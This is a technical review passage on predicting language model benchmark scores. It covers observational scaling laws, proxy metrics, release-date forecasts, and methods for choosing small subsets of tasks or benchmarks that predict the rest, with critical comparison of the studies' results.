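A general-purpose neural network has no built-in assumption about how scores continue beyond the records it was trained on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) adds such an assumption. Ruan et al. collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% alone.

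They then assumed that a model's score on a new task follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma(w \cdot S + a)$$

Here $S$ is the model's three capability numbers, $w$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the task, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If the value in brackets rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the predicted score rises from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. A steady improvement in capability can therefore look like a sudden jump in score, which a forecaster can predict if enough models fall on the lower part of the curve.

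The method also explains why size alone is a poor predictor of capability across model families. Ruan and colleagues found that capability within a family rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but the line differs between families, so one family may be more capable than another at the same amount of computation.

For their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Meta's Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. They included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models already scored near 100%. The capability numbers predicted scores much better than training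 computation or parameter count did. They also had a lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups when the researchers varied the cut-off between weak and strong models.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is a stronger test than withholding old results, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit the new models. The forecasts for the four emergent tasks held up well, but those for a set of school maths problems were somewhat off when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

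However, the method needs the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks. This makes it closer to L3 Composition than to the PaLM test in S1, because the model already exists and has been tested on other tasks. Forecasting the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet would first require predicting those scores from its training computation, which adds another source of error.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main capability number is largely a stand-in for model size. Principal component analysis is also fitted to all the variation in the scores, including measurement error, so the results can fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns built a model that treats size, capability and measurement error separately, and it predicted scores on withheld benchmarks more accurately.

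Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to get more information from models that can't yet solve a task. They run a model over a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. For instance, they check whether the next token is among the model's five most likely predictions, and how uncertain the model is. Ten such measures, each averaged in eight ways, give 80 proxy metrics. A model that gets every answer wrong may still assign a high probability to the correct next step when given the earlier ones, so a proxy metric can improve while the task score stays flat.

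The metrics worked well for comparing models from different families. Patel and colleagues used some tasks and models to learn how to combine the metrics, then used the combination to rank 18 reasoning models on tasks they had left out. The rank correlation with the actual results was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

To test extrapolation, they followed a single training run of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They fitted curves to its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over the first 80,000 training steps, then predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 0.024 with proxy metrics, 0.059 with loss and 0.055 with training computation.

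The advantage is less consistent than those averages suggest, since proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe the results on the other five as comparable, which is generous. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the error was 0.049 with proxy metrics and 0.001 with loss. But proxy metrics avoided the worst misses. Their largest error was 0.069, while both other methods had errors of about 0.13.

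The 0.024 and the 0.271 for PaLM are not directly comparable, so they don't show that forecasting has become eleven times better. The 0.024 is an average of ten single errors, and would be about 0.032 if calculated as one RMSE over the ten benchmarks. More importantly, the forecasters had different information. Patel and colleagues knew the same model's accuracy earlier in training, and its size never changed. They acknowledge that the curves may not hold across model sizes. Ye and colleagues had no results from the large PaLM in S1 and had to predict its scores on a far more varied set of tasks. Ruan and colleagues report mean squared error, which is RMSE squared, so their error of 0.01 would be an RMSE of 0.1. Their forecasts were also clearly worse when they predicted from size or training computation alone, as the PaLM test required.

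### Forecasting by scale and by date

These methods estimate how well a particular model will do, given its size, its training or its other results. People planning for AI often want to know how well the best available model will do by a certain date. That depends partly on scale, but also on better training methods and on how much computation models use when answering. Ye and colleagues gave their predictor no release dates, so it can't make that forecast.

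In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods, some based on training computation and some on release date, against past results from 38 models. They then used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of answers, and used that rating to predict benchmark scores. In February 2025 they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in the software development benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and that agents with simpler set-ups would solve 54%. They warned that these forecasts could be too low because their method left out recent gains from letting models use more computation when answering.

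A date-based forecast requires no details of the future model, but it relies on the pace of progress holding. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. Todd attributes such misses partly to doubts about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

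## Choosing a small set of tasks that predicts the rest

In L3 Composition, the predictor was still given a new model family's results on about 200 tasks, which would save a developer only a third of the testing. Ye and colleagues next asked how few tasks a developer could run on a new family, and which ones would let the predictor estimate the rest most accurately. They call such a set of tasks a "small-bench".

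### The small-bench problem

A developer with a budget of $b$ tasks picks a set $A$ from the full set $T$ of 313. The best choice is the set that gives the highest R² for the new family on the tasks left out:

$$A^* = \underset{A \subseteq T,\ |A| = b}{\arg\max}\ R^2(T \setminus A)$$

The predictor is an MLP, as in most of the earlier experiments. It trains on the other families' results and on the new family's results for the tasks in $A$. Ye and colleagues tried budgets of 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 42 tasks, the largest of which is 13% of the total.

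Trying every set would take too long, because there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose 8 tasks from 313, and training and testing one MLP took 28 seconds even after the researchers sped it up.

A set that works for only one model family isn't much use, so Ye et al. evaluated each set with 30 MLPs, one for each way to choose a new family and a different development family, used for tuning, from the six (6 × 5). The set's final score is the average R² across the 30 MLPs.

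Half of the rounds test one of the three similar BIG-G families, and the training records in those rounds always include at least one of the other two. So a developer whose model family is unlike any earlier one would probably get a lower R² than the average.

### How the researchers chose the sets

The simplest method is to choose tasks at random, and the researchers drew five random sets for each budget. They also tested BIG-bench Lite (42 tasks) and BIG-bench Hard (24 tasks), two subsets that developers already use.

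Ye et al. then searched for good sets. To save time, they used only one of the 30 rounds and compared sets by R² on that round's development family.

Greedy search adds one task at a time. It tries each of the 313 tasks alone and keeps the best, then tries each of the remaining 312 alongside it, and so on. Reaching 42 tasks took about 12,300 training runs and five days. Greedy search never drops a task, so its early picks stay in every larger set even if another combination would work better.

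"Best of 5000" draws 5,000 random sets of a given size and keeps the one with the highest R². The search took about two days. Its 8-task set consists of four-digit multiplication, chess tracking, elementary maths, past tenses, physics and three tasks about writing test questions. It shares no tasks with the 4-task set found by the same method.

The third approach groups similar tasks and picks one from each group, rather than searching for a high R². A list of weights connects each task's yes/no feature to the MLP's first layer, and tasks that affect the predictions in similar ways should end up with similar weights. The researchers used k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar items, to sort the tasks into $b$ groups by their weights, then took the task nearest the centre of each group. They expected this to give a varied set in which each task represents others like it. But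 the variety isn't always obvious from the subject matter. In one 4-task set, two were steps in writing the same kind of pronoun puzzle.

The last method adds what the researchers call task value, which is the average R² of all the random sets that included the task:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{A \ni t} R^2(A)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of random sets that included task $t$. With a budget of 8, each task appears in about $5000 \times 8/313 \approx 128$ of the 5,000 sets, alongside a different mix of tasks each time. Suppose, for illustration, that R² varies between random sets with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average over 128 sets then has a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.004, so a task that typically raises R² by 0.02 would be easy to distinguish from noise.

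The researchers kept the top quarter of tasks by value, about 78, and from these took the task nearest the centre of each group. Choosing by value alone could fill the set with near-duplicates. For example, two similar arithmetic tasks might both have high values, although the second adds little once the first is included.

### Results against BIG-bench Hard

The best 8-task set from the 5,000 draws and random sets of 16 tasks both predicted the remaining scores about as well as the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard. BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite were both poor choices for their size.

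Sets found by search consistently beat random ones, but greedy search was unstable. Its R² sometimes fell as the budget grew, and at 42 tasks it did worse than Best of 5000. Two more elaborate searches were similarly unstable. One kept four partial sets at once, and the other occasionally accepted a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The k-means sets equalled or beat Best of 5000, and restricting them to high-value tasks matched or improved their results.

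Ye and colleagues suggest that greedy search does poorly because the space of possible sets is complex and because a set that suits one round may not suit all 30. This explains why greedy search misses the best set, but it doesn't fully explain why R² falls at some points as the set grows. Each greedy set contains all the smaller ones, so a larger set always gives the predictor more information. The falls must come from the MLP using that information less effectively, or from the change in which tasks remain to be predicted.

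BIG-bench Hard consists of difficult tasks that models couldn't solve by answering directly, although reasoning step by step can improve their scores. Its weak result is probably because many of the models in these records score near chance on such tasks, which makes it hard to tell them apart. The researchers stress that BIG-bench Hard was never meant for predicting other scores, but they were still surprised that random sets did better. They recommend using the sets found by their search for general testing, and choosing tasks by hand for a specific aim, such as testing the limits of the best models.

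They also give an example of how BIG-bench Hard can mislead. It compares the 2-billion-parameter BIG-G T=1 model with GPT-3 Large, which despite its name is one of the smaller GPT-3 models:

| Source of the scores | BIG-G 2B wins | Tie | GPT-3 Large wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from BIG-bench Hard (24 tasks) | 20.1% | 70.1% | 9.8% |
| Recovered from a small-bench (24 tasks) | 19.1% | 56.3% | 24.6% |
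| Actual results on the full suite | 14.3% | 55.3% | 30.4% |

GPT-3 Large outscores BIG-G by 16.1 percentage points, but the scores recovered from BIG-bench Hard put BIG-G ahead by 10.3. The small-bench gets the order right but puts the lead at 5.5 points, about a third of its true size. Ye et al. picked this pair to illustrate a failure of BIG-bench Hard, so we can't infer from it how often a small-bench would rank two models correctly.

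### Information from the test families

Ye et al. acknowledge that having only six families makes the small-bench results unstable. They also did not fully separate selection from testing, because information about the test families reached the selection in two ways.

The first problem affects k-means, which uses task weights from the MLPs in the random-split experiments. Those MLPs were trained on records from all six families, so the weights already reflect the scores of whichever family is later treated as new.

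The second problem affects the searches. In the single round they used, four families supplied training records, one was the development family and one stayed out. The final evaluation rotated through all six as the test family. Only 5 of its 30 rounds test the family that stayed out of the search, and another 5 test the development family, whose scores they used to choose the winning set. Task value comes from the same search, so it has the same problem.

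The effect may be small, since tasks that resemble each other for one model family probably do so for others. But it favours the searched and clustered sets over random ones, which were chosen without using scores. The finding that 16 random tasks match BIG-bench Hard is therefore more reliable than the finding that 8 searched tasks do. A cleaner test would repeat the whole selection for each new family without using that family's records.

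Searching on one family also favors sets that score well by chance. If all 5,000 sets were equally good and their measured R² varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would still typically be about 0.18 above the average. Testing on other families removes most of this false gain, so the 30-round average is much more trustworthy than the R² from the search.

### Choosing questions within a benchmark

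*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) later tested careful selection on many more models. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. The methods selected questions within a single benchmark, whereas Ye and colleagues selected whole tasks. Each method had to estimate a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from the model's answers to only 50 questions.

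The simplest method uses a model's average on 50 random questions as the estimate of its accuracy on the whole benchmark. When the earlier and new models were a random split of the same group, this estimate was off by 4.8 percentage points on average. Using the earlier models' results to fit a regression, a formula that predicts accuracy on the whole benchmark from the answers to 50 random questions, cut the error by 37%. Repeating this with 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best set brought the reduction to 42%, so most of the gain came from the regression.

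The results were very different when Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used the weakest half of the models to predict the top 30%. The searched regression's error was 185% higher than that of the plain average of 50 random questions. Going from 50 to 200 questions reduced the regression's error only from 12.8 points to 11.1, while the plain average's fell from 4.6 to 2.0. The regression had learned a relationship that holds for weak models but not for strong ones. The MLP failed on the largest PaLM in a similar way.

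Only one method still beat the plain average, by 12.6%. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the earlier models' results, then uses the 50 real answers to correct the prediction. For example, suppose a model gets 60% of the 50 questions right, and the predictions average 58% on those questions and 63% on the rest of a large benchmark. The predictions are 5 points higher on the rest, so the method adds 5 points to the model's 60% and estimates 65%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out.

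The paper also says that asking more questions can be competitive, and reports that a plain average with twice as many questions beats every other method, even among similar models. Its own averages don't support the second claim, since the plain average of 100 questions was off by 3.3 points, while the searched regression was off by 2.7 with only 50.

### BenchPress and recent models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos returned to choosing whole benchmarks, this time with recent models. Their method, BenchPress, uses a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They found that two numbers per model predict missing scores better than one number or several. The first is roughly general ability. The second separates models that are relatively stronger at coding and long documents from those relatively stronger at web research and competition maths.

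They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. Those parts are small, which makes this evidence weaker than it sounds. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, so five factors would be enough to explain even unrelated scores completely.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then chose benchmarks greedily. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error was 3.93 points out of 100. With five cheaper benchmarks, the error rose to 4.55 points.

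However, they chose and scored these sets on the same table, and they acknowledge that the results don't estimate how well a fixed set would work on new models. They also counted the scores on the chosen benchmarks as predictions with no error. Five benchmarks can account for up to 420 of the 2,604 known scores (16%), in which case the reported median is the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

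A stricter test used 27 later models. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's scores picked at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. This is good evidence that a few results on a new model make its other scores much easier to predict, but the error falls partly because the known scores again count as zero errors. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of its errors are zero before BenchPress predicts anything.

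### Whether careful selection matters

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than the number, while Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that selection plays a fairly minor role. They differ partly because the first group was selecting whole benchmarks and the second was selecting questions within a benchmark. Fifty random questions from one benchmark will usually cover it reasonably well, but five random benchmarks could easily all miss something important, such as coding.

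Missing scores probably also explain some of the greedy sets' advantage over random sets. In the BenchPress comparison, a model's score on a chosen benchmark is available only if somebody has published it. Only 23% of the table is filled, so five random benchmarks give an average model about 1.2 known scores. The greedy sets consist largely of popular benchmarks, so they give most models more. A developer who ran five random benchmarks would have all five scores.

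*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) tests this more directly. Across 11 tables of scores, Smola chose whole benchmarks using one group of models and measured R² on another. On an earlier BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no selection method was significantly better than random choice for any number of benchmarks. With five benchmarks, one method had an expected R² of 0.76 based on correlations in its training data, but its R² on the other models was −0.09. The models in this table have too few scores in common to show reliably which benchmarks predict which. This doesn't refute the BenchPress result, because Smola used a different predictor and a smaller table, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of selection could come from scoring the sets on the data used to choose them.

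Selection did help on fuller tables, mainly when the budget was tiny. On a set of 56 tests for models that turn text into numerical representations, Smola's recommended method beat random choice by 0.157 in R² with one test, but by only 0.023 with five, which was not statistically significant. The method gives a set $A$ the score

$$F(A) = \sum_j \max_{i \in A} r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, with negative values counted as zero. A set scores well if every benchmark has a close match in it. Smola compared this with repeatedly adding whichever benchmark the current set predicts worst. That also gives a varied set, but it tends to pick oddities that predict nothing except themselves, and it was never significantly better. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that variety works best in combination with task value.

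BIG-bench's records are far more complete than BenchPress's, but they cover fewer models. Smola tested selection methods on another sparse table, which covers 118 models, and found that none did better than random choice when they could learn from only a tenth of the models.
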